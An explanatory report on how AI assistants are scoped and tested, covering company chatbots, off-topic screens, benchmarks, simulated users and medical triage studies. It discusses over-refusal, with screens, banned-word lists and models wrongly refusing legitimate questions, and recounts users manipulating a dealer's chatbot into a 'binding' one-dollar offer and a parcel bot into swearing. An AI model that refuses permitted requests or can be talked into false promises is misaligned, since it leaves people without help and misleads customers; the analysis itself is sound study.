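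OpenAI does not seem to have published a breakdown of what people ask Dots to do, and such a count would miss what Dots do without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they will look for ways to help "before you ask", for instance by noticing that an internet bill has gone up. Ortiz began receiving useful notices after setting up a Dot, without typing a request. Similarly, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta figures showing that more than 4 million people used Muse in a week, but only a little over 3 million gave it a prompt. For agents like these, a company would need to count actions as well as requests, including each agent's messages, purchases and deletions, and how often its user tried to undo one.

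## Company chatbots with a narrow job, and ways to set a scope

Meta and OpenAI want Muse and Dots to handle almost any task, but many other companies want an assistant that only answers questions about their own parcels or flights. They usually build it on a general model, which can also write poems and discuss religion, and then try to limit it to a scope, the set of requests they want it to handle.

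### A one-dollar car, a rude parcel bot and a bereavement fare

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. Colin Fraser, posing as a manager there, got it to cut the price of a 2020 Trax from $18,633 to $17,300, The Decoder reported. Chris Bakke got it to agree to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar. The chatbot called this "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies", according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*. The Tahoe's usual price was $58,195, and the dealer soon took the chatbot down, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT error offers customer a Chevy for $1* (2023).

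About a day after the posts appeared, The Autopian tried chatbots from the same supplier, Fullpath, and found that they now refused questions unrelated to cars. That restriction would not have prevented the one-dollar deal, because the price of a Chevrolet is on topic at a Chevrolet dealer. Preventing it would have required a limit on what the chatbot could promise.

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. The chatbot could not give him any information, pass him to a person or supply a phone number, according to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*. Beauchamp then asked it for a joke and tried other experiments, according to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*. The chatbot swore and wrote a poem about how terrible DPD was. DPD told TechInformed that it had used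 AI in its chat successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update.

Beauchamp was clearly testing the chatbot's limits by the end, but only after it had failed to handle an ordinary request. Blocking jokes and poems would have prevented the publicity for DPD, but it wouldn't have helped Beauchamp get the parcel.

The third case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on the airline's web page, which the answer linked to, they could not, and Air Canada refused a refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88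 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

Restricting the chatbot's topics would not have helped, because an airline's chatbot should answer questions about bereavement fares. Air Canada could have prevented the error with a fixed answer copied from its policy, or by checking each answer against that policy. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. Moffatt's conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

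Restrictions can also block customers with ordinary questions. In January 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reported one such case. The chatbot probably used a list of banned words that included "virgin", which the company's customers can hardly avoid because it is part of the company's name.

### Screening requests before the model sees them

Before large language models, a typical company chatbot sorted each message into one of a fixed list of "intents", such as checking a bank balance, and then ran the matching program. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) point out that such a chatbot will inevitably get requests outside its list, because most users don't know what is on it. To build their dataset, known as CLINC150, they paid online workers to write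 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 that fitted none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

The most accurate classifier assigned the right intent to 97% of in-scope requests but recognized only 40% of out-of-scope ones. With more out-of-scope training examples, the best system recognized 66%. Such examples were also difficult to write. When the researchers asked workers for requests outside the 150 intents, only about 69% of the requests they received were out of scope.

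A company launching a chatbot has no real off-topic requests to learn from. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency used GPT-4o to invent them. They generated more than two million pairs, each with a system prompt and a user message that was either relevant to it or not. They used some of these pairs to train small classifiers that judge whether a message fits a given system prompt, so one classifier can serve many chatbots.

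On about 17,000 new pairs, the best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse such messages did nearly as well, at 97% and 94%, though it had also written the test. On three collections of harmful prompts from other sources, the best classifier caught only 74% to 83%, while another, which had caught fewer of the invented messages, caught 86% to 99%. Harmful prompts are an unusual kind of off-topic message, but the reversal suggests that a company shouldn't choose a filter based on invented messages alone.

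In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a screen for off-topic requests that uses a model's internal activity and learns only from in-scope examples. It had much more trouble with off-topic requests that resembled in-scope ones than with requests from a different field. For a home insurer, for example, a request for a sonnet is easy to reject, but a question about whether to sue the neighbor whose tree fell on the roof is harder, and customers are more likely to ask it.

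### How an accurate screen can block mostly legitimate requests

Suppose 2% of requests are off-topic, and a screen catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests:

| | Off-topic | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |

The screen blocks 294 legitimate requests and 190 off-topic ones, so 61% of the people it turns away had a proper question. In general:

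off-topic share of blocked requests = (s × c) / (s × c + (1 − s) × w)

Here s is the share of requests that are off-topic, c is the share of those that the screen catches, and w is the share of legitimate requests it blocks. Most of the requests this screen blocks would be off-topic only if off-topic requests exceeded about 3.1% of traffic. If they made up 2%, the company would have to cut w from 3% to about 0.2% for nine in ten blocked requests to be off-topic.

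About half of the test messages that Chua and colleagues used were off-topic, which makes any filter look more precise than it would be in real use. Their best classifier's results imply that it wrongly blocked about 1% of legitimate messages. If 2% of users' messages were off-topic, about a third of the messages it blocked would be legitimate. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that they used to classify messages without training it for the task, the share would be over 70%.

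A company therefore has to decide how bad each error is. Larson and colleagues worried more about missed off-topic requests, because their chatbots would respond by running the wrong program, while a person wrongly turned away could try again. A language model that misses an off-topic request, such as a question about sports, usually gives a competent answer, which does the company little harm, but a wrongful block still leaves a customer without help.

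In some fields, failing to catch an out-of-scope request can still have serious consequences. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), an assistant in clinical research software meant only to explain settings could break rules by suggesting a treatment, even if the suggestion were medically correct.

### Training a model to stay on topic

Another approach is to train the assistant's own model on conversations that go off topic. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, such as banking, health and travel. Each conversation had detailed instructions for the chatbot and five "distractors", messages meant to draw it away from its job. After booking a flight, for example, the user might ask how to get a pilot's license. The correct response was always a set sentence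 declining to answer.

The researchers tested on conversations about banking, a field they had kept out of training. They then had two experts write distractors by hand for 20 of these conversations.

| Model | Machine-written distractors declined | Expert-written distractors declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% |
| Mixtral | 47% | 5% |
| Model trained on GPT-4's conversations | 99% | 75% |
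| Model trained on Mixtral's conversations | 99.8% | 95% |

Training helped a lot, but most models did much worse against distractors written by human experts than against machine-written ones. Two thirds of the machine-written distractors simply changed the subject, compared with a third of the experts'. The experts' distractors more often stayed near the topic but broke some other instruction. If a chatbot has just booked a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is easy to recognize as off-topic, but a request for the best beaches near Miami sounds like part of the conversation.

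Whether the chatbot should refuse to name a beach is also debatable. The model that declined 95% of the experts' distractors also declined some proper questions, which made up about a fifth of its refusals on that test. A company that trains a model this way has to retrain it if the boundary is in the wrong place, but it can adjust a separate screen in an afternoon.

### Instructions in the system prompt

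The easiest method is to tell the model its job in the system prompt. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on attacks against narrow assistants, gives a sample prompt for a recipe helper. The prompt tells the model to decline unrelated requests in one polite sentence. In the prompt's examples, the helper declines to name the capital of France but explains how to bake a chocolate cake without eggs.

To see how well such prompts work, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 narrow assistants, including one for human resources and one for a bank. Their test, *OffTopicEval*, uses in-scope questions that ChatGPT wrote and people checked, along with 3,351 off-topic exam questions. They also had a language model disguise each exam question as something the assistant might properly handle. The results in English include:

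| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

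The best models in 2025 already followed a narrow prompt well, but many cheaper ones, which a company might prefer for a simple chatbot, did not. GPT-4o mini refused nearly everything off-topic, but it also refused more than a third of the questions it was meant to answer. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may also fail in serious ways. They mention the Air Canada case, but that chatbot failed on a permitted question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results also fit their argument poorly, since it answered most plain exam questions but refused most disguised ones. It may have classed the plain questions as harmless and the disguised ones as suspicious.

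The test probably overstates how well the models handle in-scope questions. Three people had to agree that each question was in scope, which removed the borderline questions that cause the most wrongful refusals.

One off-topic answer made later ones more likely. Llama-3.3, set up as the human resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a single disguised one. Microsoft had capped the length of Bing Chat's conversations because of a similar problem.

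Lei and colleagues tried following each user message with a reminder to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of in-scope ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised questions, but its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 97% to 57%. A company that copied the reminder from another company's chatbot without testing it could end up refusing nearly half of its customers' in-scope questions.

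### Fixed answers and limits on tools

A fixed answer is text that someone at the company wrote and approved in advance. It would have suited Moffatt's question, because the fare policy was the same for everyone. It also works for refusals, since a model that writes its own refusal may start discussing the topic while explaining why it can't. But people have to foresee each question, and the text can go out of date. Facebook went further when it replaced M with a few set suggestions.

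A fixed refusal can also leave someone stuck. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes a university assistant for questions about academic policy, reports that strict screens often rejected valid questions because of one word. When the assistant rejects a question, it searches for related policies and offers reworded versions that the student can click.

The remaining method is to limit what the chatbot can do, whatever it says. A dealer's chatbot that can look up prices but can't create an order can still make an absurd promise, but it can't send out a car. These limits need to be in the software around the model. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safe behavior in a model's text does not carry over to its use of tools, so a model that properly refuses in words may still act wrongly through a tool. Limiting tools doesn't prevent bad advice, though, and Air Canada lost money because of text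 its chatbot wrote.

### How GOV.UK Chat combines the methods

The British government's GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Claude, answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. It uses several of these methods at once. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service explains that a model first sorts each message into a type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer, and the software handles each type differently. For questions that guidance can answer, it finds relevant pages and instructs Claude to answer only from those. One check screens the user's message, and another screens the answer before the user sees it. If the guidance covers only part of a question, Claude gives a partial answer.

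The government chatbot *GOV.UK Chat* takes no actions for users and rejects any message containing something that looks like an email address, phone number or card number, according to its official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The filter protects privacy, but it also blocks someone who pastes in a suspicious sender's address to ask whether an email is really from the tax office.

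In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into inappropriate answers, about 2% of the questions, and says the chatbot's safeguards stopped all of them. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions, and reviewers rated 90% of answers accurate, up from 76% at the start.

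The 12% of in-scope questions that went unanswered may be the bigger problem. If only half of the 26,000 questions had been in scope, that rate would leave about 1,560 unanswered, three times the number of attempted tricks. Some users had phrased their questions ambiguously, so the team had the chatbot ask what they meant. Others wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the chatbot could not offer. People also brought government business to the comments under the team's blog post about the pilots, where they asked for help with a council tax bill and with proving their identity to the companies register.

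The service opened to all users of the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, so the team could watch how people used it. The Government Digital Service (2026) reported more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the first weeks, and performance similar to that of the latest pilot.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as shown by the instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that could result from human behavior the provider can reasonably expect. A user can misuse a system in this sense without breaking a rule or meaning any harm, for example by asking a bank's chatbot a legal question.

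Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans, must consider the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. An ordinary parcel chatbot is not high-risk, so its provider's main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

This approach is hard to apply to a model that can do almost anything. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on "their capabilities" (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The makers of these models must document each model's intended tasks and permitted uses. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks.

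A general model's purpose matters again under the EU AI Act once a business puts the model to a particular use. A company that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on a provider's duties, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. But the Act does not treat people using AI for personal matters as businesses deploying it. When millions of people start asking ChatGPT about their marriages, the mix of requests changes a great deal, but nobody has formally changed the model's purpose. Any duty to notice that shift would have to come from the rules on general-purpose models, which focus on large-scale risks.

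Only part of the Act applies in December 2026. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI took effect on August 2, 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment passed that year postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and for others to August 2028. The Act therefore does not yet require providers of high-risk systems to plan for foreseeable misuse. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and the amendment mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to gain time.

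### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide decisions about scope

A company that builds a chatbot on GPT or Claude shares control of the chatbot's scope with the model's maker and the user. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's firm rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the product, then the user's. If a developer limits the model to cooking, a user can't lift that limit by asking. Where nobody has given an instruction, the model follows OpenAI's defaults, which developers and users can often change.

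OpenAI's usage policies bind the people using the model. The October 2025 version bars customers from offering tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, so a developer isn't allowed to make GPT act as a doctor just by writing a system prompt.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a similar order of trust. Claude should treat a business customer (an "operator") somewhat like an employer. It should follow restrictive instructions if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather because customers could take its answer as a prediction about delays. Operators can also give users more or less freedom.

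The two documents handle unforeseen requests similarly. OpenAI wants the model to consider the purpose behind its instructions as well as their wording. Anthropic wants Claude to judge what the operator would probably want. For example, Claude can usually help with a general coding question even if the operator has set it up to support one piece of software. A company that wants a strict limit therefore has to state it, because a model that a dealer has told only to "help customers with our cars" may reasonably help with a short letter as well.

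Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. Its constitution says that rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It also says that, whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should give emergency contacts or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. A recipe assistant running on Claude should therefore not respond to a message about suicide merely by saying that it can only discuss recipes. Anthropic wants the model to behave this way, but an operator's own filter could still block the message before Claude received it.

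### When a narrow scope is worth the cost

The best argument for giving a chatbot a narrow scope is that the company can test it. An airline, for example, can list its fare rules and check the chatbot's answers against them, and its staff know enough about fares to recognize a wrong answer. A narrow chatbot is also easier to explain. GOV.UK Chat introduces itself to new users in three messages, and the first states what the chatbot is for.

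None of this requires the chatbot to refuse every request outside its job. A company could thoroughly test its chatbot's answers about fares and still let it suggest a beach. Refusing makes the most sense when a wrong answer could cause serious harm or make the company liable, as with medicines, and the least when the user just wants a joke. DPD was embarrassed mainly by its chatbot's insults, which it could have banned while still allowing humor.

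A narrow scope works badly for people whose problems don't match the company's categories. A person asking about a bereavement fare may also need to know how to bring a body home or what to do about the dead person's ticket. Someone who can't pay an energy bill may mention that they have stopped eating properly. A filter trained to recognize billing questions might turn them away for mentioning this, even though it is the most important detail.

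Refusing can also mean repeating a referral the user has already declined. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots on conversations about suicidal thoughts. Those that kept referring the user elsewhere were much less likely to present themselves as a source of support (a correlation of −0.80). The study examined only the chatbots' replies, so it doesn't show which approach helps people more. Repeating a helpline number may save someone who would otherwise rely on a chatbot, but it may also end the only conversation they were willing to have.

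How much a refusal harms someone depends partly on where they can go next. DPD's chatbot could not even give Beauchamp a phone number. The Government Digital Service is working on a way for GOV.UK Chat to pass people to the right department's staff within the same app.

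## Benchmarks and simulated users compared with real requests

The makers of a general assistant can't list everything people will ask, so they mostly rely on benchmarks. OpenAI found in 2022 that public datasets matched its customers' requests poorly. Researchers have tried to fix this by building benchmarks from real requests, asking users to compare models, and using language models to simulate users.

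### Climate questions in a benchmark and in use

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared 6,070 opening questions about climate change from real users with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models had generated from textbooks. Half of the user questions came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and half from ClimateQ&A, a specialist chatbot that members of the French public had used.

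A language model labeled each question by its topic, what the user wanted and the form of answer expected. It gave up to three labels of each type, with the most relevant first. If a question had three labels of one type, the first counted for a half, the second for a third and the last for a sixth.

| | More common in the benchmark | More common among users | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Atmospheric science | Climate policy, the energy transition | About 63 points |
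| Intent | Looking up a fact | Advice, practical writing | About 40 points |
| Form | A single value, a brief statement, multiple choice | Paragraphs, lists | Up to 37 points |

The differences in intent and form remained when the researchers compared only questions about atmospheric science. Adding quiz questions about carbon taxes would therefore fix the difference in topics but not the differences in intent and form.

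ClimaQA is only one benchmark and was designed to test scientific knowledge, so some mismatch with real requests is unsurprising. The comparison also used only the first message of each conversation, so it can't show how people followed up.

The researchers also collected 1,023 questions from climate forums on Reddit. The topics closely matched those in people's chatbot requests, with a similarity of at least 0.85 (1 means identical proportions). A designer with no chatbot logs could learn a lot about likely topics from a forum, but would underestimate how often people ask a general chatbot to write something.

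Comparisons across all kinds of use seem to be rarer. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 16,000 real agent sessions, half of them from an assistant they had deployed internally. About 76% of sessions had more than one user message, and in 39% of those the user explicitly corrected the agent. Their own assistant's training data had contained only single-turn tasks. Outsiders can't check the internal half, and the researchers used a list of words to detect corrections, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from labeling errors alone.

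### Building a benchmark from real requests

WildBench, which Lin, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its 1,024 tasks from WildChat. The researchers removed very short and very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, toxic messages, near-duplicates and anything not in English. They then had language models rate the difficulty of the remaining requests and dropped those that every model rated easy. People reviewed the final selection.

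Each task has a checklist of questions for judging an answer. For a holiday plan, one question might be whether the plan stays within the budget. A language model uses the checklist to rate each answer from 1 to 10. Separately, it compares the answer with those of three reference models and judges whether it is much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse than each. Language models tend to favor long answers, so a slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

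For leading models, these two scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with ratings from Chatbot Arena users on hard prompts. This suggests that the automated judge is a good substitute for those users' votes. The correlations are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because WildChat and Chatbot Arena both attracted enthusiasts.

Keeping only hard prompts in a benchmark makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but most real requests may be easy. Suppose 90% of requests are easy and 10% are hard. The current model fails on 2% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones, for an overall failure rate of 4.8%. Its replacement fails on 4% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 5.6%. The replacement would look better on a benchmark of hard prompts even though it fails more often overall. Users may also judge it harshly, since people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments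 lost more confidence in a model when it failed on an easy problem than on a hard one.

WildBench also filters out long WildChat conversations. Jin and colleagues found that most user messages late in these conversations are further attempts at an earlier request, so WildBench can't measure how well a model handles someone who has already explained the problem five times.

### Letting users vote

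Chatbot Arena doesn't need a fixed set of questions, because visitors vote on two models' answers to whatever they ask. The site turns the votes into ratings using a formula like the one for chess players:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. The questions change as visitors' interests change, and a company can't simply train its model on an answer key.

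However, the site's visitors, mostly hobbyists and researchers, vote soon after reading the answers, usually before they could have followed any advice in them. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues criticized Chatbot Arena for letting some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on such data could more than double a model's win rate on a test made from Arena prompts.

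Private testing can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each one's measured rating by 10 points in either direction. The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this error, but not any advantage a company gained by using the tests to learn what Arena's visitors like.

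The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that they had publicly described their policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024. They said any company could submit models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use. The point about scores is reasonable, but a small laboratory that can afford to build only one version gains little from being allowed to submit 27. An Arena rating is still good evidence of what the site's visitors prefer, as long as readers know how many versions the company tried.

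### How simulated users differ from people

To test how an assistant handles a long conversation, which neither WildBench nor a single vote shows, developers can use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The simplest method is to give an ordinary assistant model a task and tell it to act like a person who wants help. Researchers have also trained models on the user's side of real conversations.

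In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real users in WildChat conversations. They split each user's request into up to seven parts and tracked when the user mentioned each one. On average, real users revealed 56% of the request in their first message, while two ordinary models playing users, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revealed 70% to 77%. An assistant that never asks questions would therefore do better with these simulated users than with people.

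The researchers also trained a new simulator, UserLM-2.0.

| Behavior | Real users | Ordinary models playing users | Other specially trained models | UserLM-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that only repeat earlier information | 33% | 36–57% | 10–32% | 33% |
| Messages that mention no part of the request | 7% | 4–24% | 19–51% | 4% |
| Median words per part of the request | 34 | 77–190 | 54–315 | 59 |

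When simulating users, ordinary models mostly stayed on task but wrote too much and repeated themselves. Models specially trained for the role sounded more like people but tended to wander off the subject or stop before they had explained what they wanted. If a simulated user forgets to mention the budget for a trip, the assistant may be blamed for exceeding it.

The user simulator UserLM-2.0 was rewarded in training for conveying the whole request and for fooling a program that distinguished simulated users from real ones. The researchers retrained that program every 25 steps because the simulator learned a few tricks that always worked against a fixed one. They counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the request, ended properly, avoided basic errors and fooled at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46% of the time, compared with 14%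 for the best earlier simulator and 7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13% for requests with seven parts.

Only 80% of the real conversations passed the same test, so the test rejects some normal behavior. To train UserLM-2.0, the researchers removed WildChat conversations with a single user message and applied other filters, which left about 199,000 of 3.2 million. The simulator therefore imitates users who kept talking, and may be a poor guide to people who would have left after one bad answer.

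In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as "a human user" and 2,102 when given a character to suit the task, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes. It revealed too much about itself even with the simpler prompt, and more with the detailed characters. Simulated users generally praised the assistant more than people did, so the assistant's handling of complaints goes largely untested.

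Real users sometimes asked for different kinds of help than simulated users did. Real job seekers mostly asked a chatbot to write or revise something, such as a résumé, while job seekers simulated by GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve one.

Simulators allow comparisons that would be difficult with people. *PersonaChatBench*, by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), gives different simulated users the same task and, in five of its six fields, the same opening question and first answer. Deng and colleagues found that a model could do a task well without meeting the needs the user had expressed, such as a request for simpler explanations. Simulations can reveal this kind of weakness, but researchers would need real users to confirm how often it matters. The paper also cites evidence that language models used as judges tend to favor their own writing, which is a reason for caution about WildBench's scores.

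### People using chatbots to judge medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested models alone, with people and with simulated people on the same problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

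The researchers then recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. The last group mostly used search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service site. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
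|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Odds 1.76 times those of people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The transcripts help explain the drop from 95% to under 35%. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people. So roughly 26 points of the drop had occurred by the time the models made their suggestions, and at least another 34 occurred between those suggestions and people's final answers.

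Part of the first loss came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person began with only part of what the model needed. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

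The second loss occurred partly because people had to choose among suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Standard tests would not have revealed this. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80% on these questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

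The simulated patients chose the right level of care about as often as the models did alone, so adding them gave little extra warning of the trouble real people would have. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. All of them were GPT-4o following a short instruction. A simulator like UserLM-2.0 might do better, but it would also need testing against people.

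Participants imagined an illness from a written description. Someone who is actually ill can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or in pain. Naming the condition also matters less than getting the right care, and the gap between the models and the people using them was much smaller on that measure.

### Whether newer models would help people more

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. One of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Those studies only partly support this, because they mostly test models without people.

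OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions, in January 2026. In a test with 60 scenarios written by clinicians, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to a University of Nebraska Medical Center abstract, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (2026) questions how much of this result came from the test's format. When five newer models received messages written as a patient might write them, without exam instructions or a forced choice, their average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. An artificial test can make a model look worse as well as better. The patient-style test was still artificial, because researchers wrote the messages and nobody had to act on the replies.

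Newer models still have trouble getting missing information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, and found that they often advised non-urgent care when they should have asked another question. On PersonaChatBench's health tasks, the best of 20 recent models, MiniMax M3, covered only 62% of what a good consultation should ask about. It also had the lowest average across five fields, so a company choosing a health assistant by overall score would have ranked it last.

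Doctors learn to ask such questions when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy cases in tests. It cites a 1975 study in which doctors could reach the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone for 66 of 80 new patients.

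The closest thing to a newer replication with people is a Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. It randomly assigned people to a chatbot or an internet search. According to a registry summary on Syfrah, the chatbot used DeepSeek. The trial is complete, but its results do not seem to be published. Newer models may help people more than 2024 models did, but there is no evidence yet of how much more.

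### Which test to use for which users

| Test | What it can establish | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark from real requests | Whether a new model answers the selected requests better than the old one | The people in the log, minus those whose requests the filters removed |
| Users' votes | Which answer people prefer on first reading | People who choose to visit the site and vote |
| Simulated users | Whether an assistant can fail in a given kind of conversation | No real group, until someone checks the simulator against one |
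| Trial with people | Whether the assistant helps people do better than they would without it | People like the participants, on similar tasks |

A company could use the cheaper tests to find likely problems and save trials with people for requests where a bad answer could do serious harm. Such trials may be fairly affordable. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, although the doctors' and researchers' time probably cost far more.

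## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new model's failures

The tests described so far require someone to write requests, select them or recruit people to make them. A company replacing an assistant with a newer version can instead reuse the conversations people had with the old one. OpenAI described a method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation, in June 2026.

### How Deployment Simulation works

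Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the released model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have software search these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
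4. Fix the instructions for a classifier that detects each fault, old or new, and count how often each one occurs. These counts are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same classifiers on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model for a week of dinners, complained that two contained nuts, and then asked for a shopping list. The new model would receive all three messages and the old model's first two replies, and would write only the list. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

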